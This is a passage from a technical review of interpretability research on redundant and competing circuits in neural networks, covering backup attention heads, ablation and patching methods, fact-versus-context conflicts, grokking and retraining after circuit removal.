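Sheaves A and B share 64.2% of the components that either one uses, so they differ mainly in how they connect the same heads and MLP layers. The number of circuits therefore depends on whether one compares their components or their connections. Ablating a whole head, as most studies of self-repair do, would often damage both sheaves.

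The answer also depends on how strict the test is. A sheaf passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, whatever it does to the other tokens. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with another search method, Edge Pruning. When they optimized circuits only for solving the name task, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections. When they optimized circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, this figure rose to 34.0%. Some of the variety therefore comes from using a lenient test, although even the stricter test did not lead to a single circuit.

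### What the theorem assumes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a proof that low-overlap circuits exist. The proof ignores normalisation and treats the network as locally linear, so that on a given prompt each connection adds a fixed amount to each logit, apart from a small error. It assumes that the model's top answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, and that reducing the model to either of the two low-overlap circuits moves no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2. The top answer's logit can then fall by at most δ and any other answer's can rise by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ, which is less than γ, and the top answer stays the same.

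The remaining assumption, which matters most, is that there are two sets of connections with low overlap whose total contributions to the logits nearly match. If so, both sets give the same answers as the full model. This argument is valid, but it assumes the redundancy exists.

The paper tries to justify this assumption by counting. If only a limited number of results can be told apart, there are more possible subsets of connections than distinguishable results, so at least two subsets must produce nearly the same result. But both could still disagree with the full model, and only the separate assumption about δ rules this out.

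The counting argument also weakens as the test set grows. In the simplified graph used for the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 removable connections, and so fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of any given size. Each logit on each prompt at least doubles the number of possible results the proof has to cover, so the guarantee fails once there are 156 logits in total across the prompts. The experiments use a much finer graph, which makes the guarantee's condition easier to meet, but each added prompt still makes it harder. The evidence for multiple circuits comes far more from the experiments than from the theorem.

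### Sufficient alone, but does the network use it?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backups because they are already present and active during normal operation. The isolation test does not establish this, because it shows only that a subgraph can perform the task when everything else is silent. It does not show whether the intact network relies on that subgraph or falls back on it only after damage.

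The researchers' own results suggest that one of the two claims can be true without the other. When they removed sheaf A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 connections were still in place. If A and B were the two inputs of an OR gate, B should have kept accuracy near 100%.

B was sufficient in isolation but did not work as a fallback, and there are several possible reasons. The search that found A favoured sheaves whose removal makes the rest of the network fail, so it may have selected connections whose loss is especially disruptive. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both sheaves. Or the roughly 30,000 connections outside both sheaves may overwhelm B's signal, since they are inactive in the isolation test but active here. Running B alone without the 96 shared connections would help distinguish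 these explanations.

The gap is clearer in an even smaller sheaf of just three connections, which the researchers found by intersecting the circuits they already had and searching what remained. The connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. The value input determines what a head copies, but not where it attends. With everything else set to zero, the model still favoured the right name 86.7% of the time.

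Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. In the isolated sheaf, no information about the words reaches the parts of the head that control attention, so it presumably attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the sheaf solves the task using a head that normally makes the right answer less likely. The paper does not propose this explanation, but it follows fairly directly from the sheaf's connections.

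The researchers also removed these connections from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above when they removed any one, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. On the interaction measure, this looks like strong redundancy. But the three connections form a chain, so removing one should already stop any signal that needs all three. Removing a second must therefore lower accuracy through other routes, and it is unclear which ones.

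The earlier evidence for backups in GPT-2 small supports the other claim, because it came from ablating part of a working model. It shows what the network does after a particular loss, which an isolated subgraph cannot show. The backups do not have to perform the task in isolation for this evidence to hold.

### Different circuits for different inputs

Several circuits for one task aren't necessarily redundant, because the network may use them for different inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a hint of this. When the three connections above were forbidden, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full name task, but it found sparse, working circuits when it handled the two possible orders of the names separately.

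Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this more broadly in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. On their scale, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated.

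The researchers tested 136 pairs of circuits in three models. In only 43 pairs did transfer work in both directions, with each circuit staying faithful on the other's variant. One circuit transferred in 86 pairs and neither did in 7, so 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded. A failure could be small, because the researchers counted any loss of faithfulness larger than their estimate of the noise. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

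Transfer in only one direction is compatible with a shared mechanism, since the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier variant needs. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are few. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall proportions may not apply to other tasks.

If two circuits handle different inputs, neither is a backup for the other. Removing one should reduce performance on some prompts and leave it unchanged on the rest, but an average over all prompts would make this look like partial redundancy.

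A search can also make the opposite mistake and merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Of the merged circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The merged circuit's high faithfulness could not show that it contained two mechanisms.

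To avoid this, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether the circuits transfer.

### When a task's circuit belongs to every task

Damage from an ablation can also reveal little about the task being tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the accuracy lost on a task when that task's own circuit is ablated with the accuracy lost when other tasks' circuits are ablated. The study covers six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers selected the most important 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

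| Units in the circuit | Ranking method | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 points |

Both ranking methods estimate importance from gradient-like signals instead of ablating each component in turn. When the units were whole heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Much of this effect comes from components that the circuits share. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP layers.

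Neuron-level circuits were far more specific, but they hardly described the task as a whole. The neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only about 4% of those that mattered for any one prompt. There were also exceptions to the specificity, such as the name task, where ablating the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The researchers suggest a more favourable reading, in which models reuse general operations across many tasks and this sharing helps them generalise. But shared components complicate experiments that ablate a dominant circuit to see what a suppressed one does. If both circuits depend on the same MLP layers, removing the dominant one also disables the suppressed one. The model then loses the behaviour, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that no alternative circuit existed.

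The researchers repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so setting outputs to zero does not seem to have caused the lack of specificity. Other results depend much more on the ablation method.

### The same circuit can get different scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tests this on the published circuit for the name task, keeping the circuit the same and changing only how the rest of the model is ablated. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, and the difference was statistically significant for ablating whole components but not single connections. Faithfulness also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit did better than the full model, and others gave scores below 0%. The paper points out that Wang and colleagues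 might have included different connections if they had seen such scores.

One reply is that these methods answer different questions, so their results need not agree. Another is to choose the replacement that does the least extra harm, as Li and Janson do with the constant described earlier. But that constant can miss redundancy. Suppose both inputs of an OR gate write 1 on every prompt in the test set. The best constant for each is then 1, and replacing both changes nothing, although the output would fall to 0 if both stopped writing. Optimal ablation detects the loss of information that varies between prompts, but a search for backups may also need to detect the loss of a signal that is always present.

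Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even when everyone agrees on the replacement. Researchers often treat the effect of corrupting a component as that component's own contribution. In fact it also includes the interaction with the rest of the network:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

Restoring the output of name mover 9.9 in an otherwise corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, but corrupting it in a working run lowered the lead by only 0.29. The interaction is therefore about −2.28, so corrupting the head shows very little of what it can do alone. Of the 144 heads, 9.9 ranks first in importance when measured by restoring and twelfth when measured by corrupting. The four backups that resemble name movers drop from between 4th and 12th place under restoring to between 15th and 128th under corrupting.

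Ranking heads by restoring them creates the opposite problem, because the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads score close to zero. These heads help by detecting that a name occurs twice, and a corrupted sentence with three different names has no repetition to detect. If the corrupted sentence still repeats a name, the two rankings agree much better, with a rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.51. But all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, so this method misses part of the mechanism.

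Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large gap between the effects of corrupting and restoring a component shows that its importance depends on what else is working, but not which other components it depends on. In the earlier table, three of the four backups with such a gap hardly interact with the name movers.

The researchers also examined 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, which others use to check whether a search method finds the right circuit. In 99 of them, no component had any measurable interaction with the rest of the network. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the redundancy found in trained ones.

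### Can patching wake a dormant pathway?

In subspace patching, researchers replace only part of a component's output. They choose a direction in the activation and set the activation's value along it to the value from another input. If the model's answer changes as expected, they usually infer that the direction carries the information in question. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that this inference can fail because the patch may activate a pathway that the model was not using.

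The chosen direction can change the answer only if the activation differs along it between the two inputs and later components respond to it. But a direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated ones. One is disconnected, meaning that the activation differs along it between the inputs but this difference does not affect later components. The other is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but the activation does not vary along it between the inputs.

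In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers, the disconnected part and the dormant part, and later layers read only the dormant part.

| | Disconnected part | Dormant part (read by later layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 0 |
| Other input | −1 | 0 |
| After patching the whole activation | −1 | 0 |
| After patching only the diagonal direction | 0 | −1 |

Patching the whole activation has no effect, because later layers read 0 either way. Patching only along the diagonal, halfway between the two parts, moves both numbers by −1. Later layers then read −1, which neither input produces. This may change the answer, which would make the diagonal look like where the model stores the information.

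Defenders of subspace patching reply that this description is too broad. Almost any direction that a model actually uses can be split into a part that later layers read and a part that they ignore, so finding an ignored part proves nothing. The relevant test is whether the part that later layers read varies on ordinary inputs. It does not vary in the example, but real cases may be less clear. If it were 0.1 on the original input and −0.1 on the other, the same diagonal patch would change it to −1. The pathway would be real, but the patch would make its signal ten times larger than normal.

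Comparing the subspace patch with a patch of the whole component is a useful check, because an effect that appears only with the subspace patch is suspicious. Redundancy makes this check less reliable, since patching the whole component can also have no effect when a backup elsewhere compensates. An experimenter therefore also needs to measure how far the activation normally varies along the part that later layers read, and keep the patch within that range.

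## When two strategies favour different answers, does removing the stronger one free the weaker?

A rival circuit supports a different answer from the dominant one, so the network's answer changes if the rival takes over after an ablation. A backup circuit would preserve the answer. Researchers have studied two conflicts between rival circuits closely. In one, a language model has stored a fact and then reads a statement that contradicts it. In the other, a small network has both memorised its training examples and learned the rule behind them. The weights stay frozen in every ablation described here, including those that researchers repeat at successive points in training.

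### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". It gave the copied word the higher probability on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

The heads involved also appear in the name task. The three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and backup head 10.10 were among those that most favoured the copied word. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which suppress copied words, accounted for about 70% of all the opposition from heads. Both attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but neither raises the logit of "Apple" much. The stored fact therefore benefits mostly from opposition to the copied word.

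To strengthen the stored fact, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to "Google" by five. The share of prompts on which the fact beat the copied word rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. Although later work calls this an ablation, it strengthens the heads that oppose the dominant circuit by pushing them outside their normal range, since a head's attention weights ordinarily sum to one. It removes nothing from the model. When the researchers ablated 10.7 and 11.10, the fact's share fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

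A more direct test would be to remove the copying heads. In GPT-2 small, this might shift the model towards the stored fact less than expected. On the name task, removing the name movers caused backup heads to copy the name and the suppressing heads to suppress it less. If the same happened here, both responses would help keep "Google" as the answer.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues came closer to this test with Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They switched off the head that most favoured the prompt's answer, but the stored fact's share rose only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that copying may be spread over more heads in this model, or that their method failed to find the important ones. Compensation by other heads would also explain the small effect.

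They also reproduced the original result in GPT-2 small, where the fact's share rose from 5% to 46%, but found that it depended heavily on the subject matter. More than half of the original prompts concern vehicles or computers, and many of the product names include the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On such prompts, the model might copy the "stored" fact from the product's name. After the intervention, the fact won most often in only three categories (vehicles, computers, and internet and telecom), so the experiment may partly show one copied word displacing another.

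### Switching off one side

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed attention heads supporting each answer in turn. They gave models a false statement about a country's capital, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, so they knew it could retrieve the stored answer.

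The researchers chose the heads using path patching, which Wang and colleagues had developed for the name task. They scored each head by its effect on the gap between the two answers, then zeroed the heads that most favoured the answer they wanted to weaken. Averaged over eight models, removing "context heads" raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing "memory heads" raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

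These averages cover questions about capitals, which the researchers also used to choose the heads. The table adds results for other questions, where they removed heads chosen using the capitals data. The last column is the share of answers that matched neither side.

| Model and question | Heads zeroed | Stored answer | Prompt's answer | Neither, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, capitals | Context | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 0.6% | 1.5% |
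| GPT-2 XL, countries | Context | 37.2% → 50.9% | 62.8% → 36.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, continents | Context | 30.9% → 90.5% | 69.1% → 8.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-J, capitals | Memory | 37.5% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 99.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-J, continents | Memory | 43.2% → 8.0% | 56.8% → 64.9% | 27.1% |

In both capitals rows, the side whose heads stayed in place gained almost everything the other side lost, but it was already ahead. The Llama 2 row is better evidence that removing the stronger strategy can free a weaker one without any change to the weights, because the stored answer began well behind and gained nearly all of the share the prompt's answer lost. In the last row, removing GPT-J's memory heads eliminated most of the stored answers, but about three quarters of the lost share went to answers that neither side supported.

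The scores don't fully justify the names "memory head" and "context head". A head that raises "Paris" and a head that lowers "Rome" both shift the gap towards "Paris", so both could count as memory heads. In GPT-2 small, the strongest heads on the factual side worked by lowering the prompt's answer. If some of the zeroed memory heads also did this, part of the gain for the prompt's answer came from removing that suppression rather than from removing recall.

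An attention head may not always favour the same answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) looked for heads that consistently promote either the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a component's role in memory or context is "not exclusive". *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises that work as finding that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up. Removing a context head could therefore also remove some support for the memorised answer.

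Some evidence suggests that recall is harder to free than copying. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered models by adding a vector to their activations instead of removing heads. The vector was the average difference between activations on sentences irrelevant to a question and on sentences that gave it a false answer. Adding it at 30 times its size made models ignore a false statement and recall the fact, while subtracting it at 3 times its size made them copy. The push towards recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the text less fluent. But the recall test used prompts with an authoritative statement, while the copying test used prompts with only a vague mention, so the difference in strength does not cleanly measure how deeply each strategy was suppressed.

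### A stronger rival or a weaker opponent?

As with the two readings of an idiom described earlier, the stored answer can become the top answer without gaining any support. The invented example below compares this case with two others, using the logits of three competing words.

| | Prompt's answer | Stored answer | Another word | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 15 | 13 | 12 | Prompt's answer |
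| Only the prompt's answer loses support | 11 | 13 | 12 | Stored answer |
| The stored answer gains support | 11 | 14.5 | 12 | Stored answer |
| Both answers lose support | 11 | 11.5 | 12 | Another word |

The stored answer wins in both the second and the third row, but its logit rises only in the third.

Even a higher logit for the stored answer has two possible explanations. The removed heads may have been lowering that logit directly, in which case the rival circuit's output is unchanged. Or they may have been suppressing later heads that recall the fact, and the output of those heads has now increased. Measuring each component's direct effect on the stored answer's logit before and after the removal would distinguish the two. The changes in answers that Jin and colleagues report do not show which occurred.

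The last row of the example resembles a result from GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and again multiplied the two heads' attention by five. Before the change, 2,158 prompts produced the fact and 2,171 produced the word copied from the false statement. Afterwards, 2,751 produced the fact and 175 the copied word. The copied word lost 1,996 prompts, but the fact gained only 593, and the other 1,403 produced a different word.

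The fact's share is 94% of the cases where one of the two competing answers wins, but only 64% of all prompts. Suppressing the copied word was much easier than restoring the fact. Experiments on competing strategies should therefore report how often neither answer wins, as Jin and colleagues do, because when only two answers are compared, any damage to the stronger one looks like a success for the weaker.

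### Does memorisation survive underneath a general solution?

In language models, researchers have to infer the competing circuits from their effects. But some small networks learn an algorithm simple enough to write down, so researchers can remove one strategy almost exactly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that numbers wrap around to 0 after 112 and 100 + 20 = 7.

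The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs perfectly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it abruptly began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. The logit it gives to a candidate answer c for the pair a and b is approximately a weighted sum of waves:

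logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, which is c = 7 for 100 + 20. A single wave would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, the wave with k = 14 gives 0.998 at c = 15. But the wave with k = 35 gives −0.99 there, so the sum of the waves is clearly higher at 7. The five values of k are the network's key frequencies.

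A memorised table of answers has no such regular pattern, so its contribution should be spread thinly over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to separate the two strategies. They calculated the logits for every pair, broke them down into waves, and deleted the key frequencies used by the general solution. They then measured the error on the training pairs from what was left, which they call the excluded loss. If it is low, the network can still answer its training examples without the general solution.

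This ablation acts on the logits, after every component has run, and the network has no final normalisation, so nothing can respond to the removal. A low excluded loss therefore shows that the memorised solution was already contributing before the removal, rather than taking over afterwards.

The researchers applied the test throughout training:

| Epochs | Error on training pairs | Excluded loss | Error on unseen pairs |
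|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

At the end of the first phase, removing the key frequencies does little harm because memorisation accounts for nearly all of the network's performance. During the second phase, the network does progressively worse on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, although the intact network still answers them perfectly. The general solution is replacing the memorised one before accuracy changes. By the third phase, removing the general solution leaves little that is useful on its own.

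A separate ablation of the finished network also suggests that memorisation has gone. Removing the ten directions through which the key frequencies reach the logits raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. But the 5.27 seems to be for unseen pairs, on which a memorised table would not help anyway. The excluded loss is better evidence because it is measured on the examples that the network had memorised.

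The timing explains why the same ablation can succeed at one checkpoint and fail at another. The network's training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero. Once the general solution answers the training pairs, the memorised one adds little accuracy, but weight decay still penalises its weights. Nanda and colleagues argue that this penalty removes the memorised solution, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

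Which strategy is suppressed also depends on the input. On training pairs, both strategies give the right answer, so the two circuits are redundant. On unseen pairs, the memorised solution does not contain the right answer, and its output interferes with the general algorithm's. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general algorithm as "heavily hampered" by this noise until the network removes it.

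Removing the memorised part should therefore help the general solution before grokking, and there is evidence that it does. Nanda and colleagues also ran the opposite ablation, keeping the key frequencies and deleting the others. The resulting error began to fall during the second phase, while the intact network's error on unseen pairs was still flat. Even in the finished network, where the loss was already tiny, deleting the other frequencies cut it by 70%. In this case, the weaker circuit was already partly working, but the stronger one obscured it.

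The key frequencies come from the finished network, so someone watching a network during the plateau would not yet know which ones to delete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

### A few neurons among a thousand

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar succession in a simpler network, this time by removing neurons. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Its input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to use 1,000 training examples to work out which three, and it too answered those examples correctly long before it generalised.

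To find the neurons that controlled the predictions, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights, as long as every prediction stayed the same. Early in training, this left a large, dense group. After grokking, it left only six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Until shortly before the transition, these neurons' weights had been about as large as those of other neurons. They then grew rapidly while most of the others shrank.

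They also tested the network without those six or eight neurons. On unseen inputs, its agreement with the full network fell after grokking, so by then the dense group could no longer replace the sparse one. Because all the neurons are in a single layer, removing some cannot change what the others compute, and the test again measures what the remaining neurons were already computing.

The complement test uses unseen inputs, so unlike the excluded loss, it doesn't show whether the dense group could still answer the training examples. The dense group may also do more than memorise. In a related experiment, Merrill and colleagues found that a transformer learning addition did better than chance on unseen pairs before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, so it had apparently learned that order doesn't matter.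 A network learning division, where order does matter, got almost no unseen examples right at that stage.

The sparse group's weights increased, but training caused this growth, without any ablation. These frozen-weight tests cannot show whether removing the dense group would have made its sparse rival grow faster, because that depends on how the two groups compete for the training signal.

### When the rival is built on the dominant circuit

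In the grokking experiments, the strategies are largely separate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which the strategies overlap. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers deliberately wrong. To fit the training data, a network had to learn addition and also memorise the wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143.

In the reverse of grokking, the network first learned to add, and for a while it gave the right sum, 5485, even on the mislabelled examples. It later switched to the wrong answers it had been shown. The finished network still computed the right sum before its last layer. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the final output step to the residual stream after each layer, and looked at the first digit of the answer. After the second-to-last layer, this gave the right digit on about 50% of mislabelled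 examples and the memorised digit on about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

On these examples, the memorised answer dominates and the correct sum is suppressed. To find out whether memorisation and generalisation share components, the researchers extracted a circuit for each in a second task, which asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and again included some wrong training answers. The circuits overlapped substantially, and the general circuit appeared to be a subset of the memorising one.

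To answer the question by reasoning, the model must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, a step that in principle isn't needed to memorise a wrong answer to the whole question. Du and colleagues located the directions in the residual stream from which a simple classifier could identify Drew, and deleted them until the classifier almost always failed. As a control, they deleted a random direction. Removing the intermediate result damaged correct reasoning most, but it also substantially reduced the probability of memorised answers, so memorisation relied partly on the intermediate step too.

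Ablating heads gave a more uneven result. In the two-step task, disabling the heads that gather the name and the two relationships severely damaged correct answers and damaged memorised ones less. In the addition task, disabling two heads that read the thousands digits mostly harmed correct sums. Disabling two others that read the hundreds digits harmed memorised answers about as much, but only mildly affected correct sums. This makes sense for the first digit of the answer, because the hundreds digits affect a correct sum's first digit only through a carry, whereas any digit can help identify a memorised example.

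Removing the shared part therefore weakens both strategies and frees neither. Memorised answers survive somewhat better, according to Du and colleagues because those answers draw on many input tokens and intermediate results at once.

Only a small part of the network's activity is specific to memorisation. For the mislabelled example 3536 + 4028 = 6108, one neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its pattern over other sums stayed much the same. Replacing the finished network's activations with those its neurons had produced early in training, before it memorised the mislabelled examples, sharply reduced memorisation and barely affected ordinary addition.

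Intervening on these small shifts could restore the correct sum, since the circuit that computes it stays intact. A fall in memorisation does not by itself prove that the correct sum returned, because the model might have produced a third answer. Removing the exceptions can leave addition working, but removing addition also removes much of what the exceptions rely on.

### When can a rival emerge?

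With frozen weights, a rival can emerge only if it still exists when the dominant circuit is removed. Researchers can check this in a language model by asking the question without the contradicting statement. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model already knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. On the rest, a failure to recall the fact after an intervention would be weak evidence about suppression. In a network that has grokked, little of the memorised solution can emerge because training has already removed most of it.

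The rival must also be able to work without the removed part. Overlap between the two circuits suggests that it may not, but whether the rival depends on the dominant circuit matters more than how much they share. Removing the dominant circuit on prompts with no conflict, where only the rival is needed, helps test this. If the model can no longer recall the fact on those prompts, the removal has damaged recall itself. The two circuits may be easier to separate when an image conflicts with stored knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that attention favours what the image shows, while MLP layers reinforce what the model has stored. Removing a few attention heads might therefore spare the stored knowledge.

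Finally, the weaker strategy's answer must reach the network's output and score higher than every other candidate. In the addition network, the correct sum was readable before the last layer but not after it. Removing an earlier source of the memorised answer would not help if the last layer still overrode the sum.

Sometimes there is no competing answer to remove. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier findings that models abandoned a stored answer in over 60% of cases when a passage came before the question, even if the passage was irrelevant. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, doesn't suggest who directed a film, so a circuit promoting a rival answer probably isn't what blocks the stored one.

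## If training continues after the removal, do suppressed circuits grow?

Training after a removal can change the weights, so a suppressed circuit can grow stronger. Without training, the removal can only reveal what the circuit already computed. The main reason to expect growth is that all circuits in a network learn from the same error, and a dominant circuit leaves little of it for the others. Some of the evidence comes from deleting neurons and retraining, and the rest comes from experiments that change the training data or how fast one circuit learns.

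### Two circuits learning from one error

Suppose a network should output y, and two circuits add a and b to its output. Let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(y − a − b)²

Gradient descent changes each weight θ in the second circuit in proportion to

−∂L/∂θ = (y − a − b) × ∂b/∂θ

The first factor is the error that remains after both circuits have contributed. The second is how strongly the weight affects b.

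Suppose the outputs of two circuits, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, add up to the target, y = 1. The error is zero, so training doesn't change the second circuit's weights, even if that circuit could produce the whole output alone. Deleting the first circuit sets a to zero and raises the error to 0.9. If a stays at zero, b grows towards 1, where the error is zero again. If the deleted circuit can also learn, both circuits reduce the error, so b grows less. If they are equally easy to train, they end at a = 0.45 and b = 0.55.

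The example assumes that the second circuit still exists, has trainable weights, can represent the whole task, and survives the deletion intact. Training may already have removed most of the circuit, as it had with the memorised solution by the end of grokking. The deletion also damages the second circuit if the two circuits share components, as in the networks that memorised wrong sums partly by using their addition circuit.

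Self-repair reduces the error that would drive suppressed circuits to grow. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as soon as a disappears, with no change in any weight, the remaining error is 0.2 instead of 0.9. GPT-2 small compensated for most of the loss of its name movers in this way, so further training on the name task would probably leave little error for the backup heads to learn from.

Real circuits also have several parts that must work together. Suppose b is the product of two weights, u and v. The signal for each weight is then the error multiplied by the other weight, so neither learns much while the other is small. With a held at zero and u equal to v, b grows at the rate 2b(1 − b). Starting from 0.1, it reaches 0.5 after 1.1 units of time. Starting from 0.001, it takes 3.5 units, and if both weights are exactly zero, b stays at zero. A partly formed circuit therefore develops sooner than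 one that the network must build from almost nothing.

### Retraining only the output layer

The smallest useful form of retraining changes only how the output layer weighs a network's internal features and leaves the features themselves fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with image classifiers that relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means.

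One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, water or land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The researchers trained networks on three versions of the data and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. They then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and retested the networks.

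| Backgrounds that matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The grey backgrounds removed the shortcut from the input without changing any weights. Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background could then identify the birds, so it had useful bird features that the background normally outweighed. The score for a whole image was approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much like a and b in the example above.

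Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the output layer and trained a new one on a small set in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but accuracy weighted by how common each combination was in training fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a hair-colour task where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

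The shared error may explain this result. In the original data, the background already predicted most labels, so little error was left to strengthen the connections from the bird features. Balancing the data made the background uninformative, so the error rose again. But the researchers did not delete a circuit, and the bird features gained influence on the output without growing themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the overshadowed feature the networks learned while the shortcut was present. The bird networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a new output layer, an ImageNet network that had never trained on the bird task reached 88.7% on the worst group, while networks that trained on the bird task without ImageNet reached only 53.9%. The bird networks therefore seem to have learned most of the overshadowed feature before they encountered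 the shortcut. The hair colour result is better evidence of learning alongside a shortcut, because networks without ImageNet training still reached 85.0% on that task.

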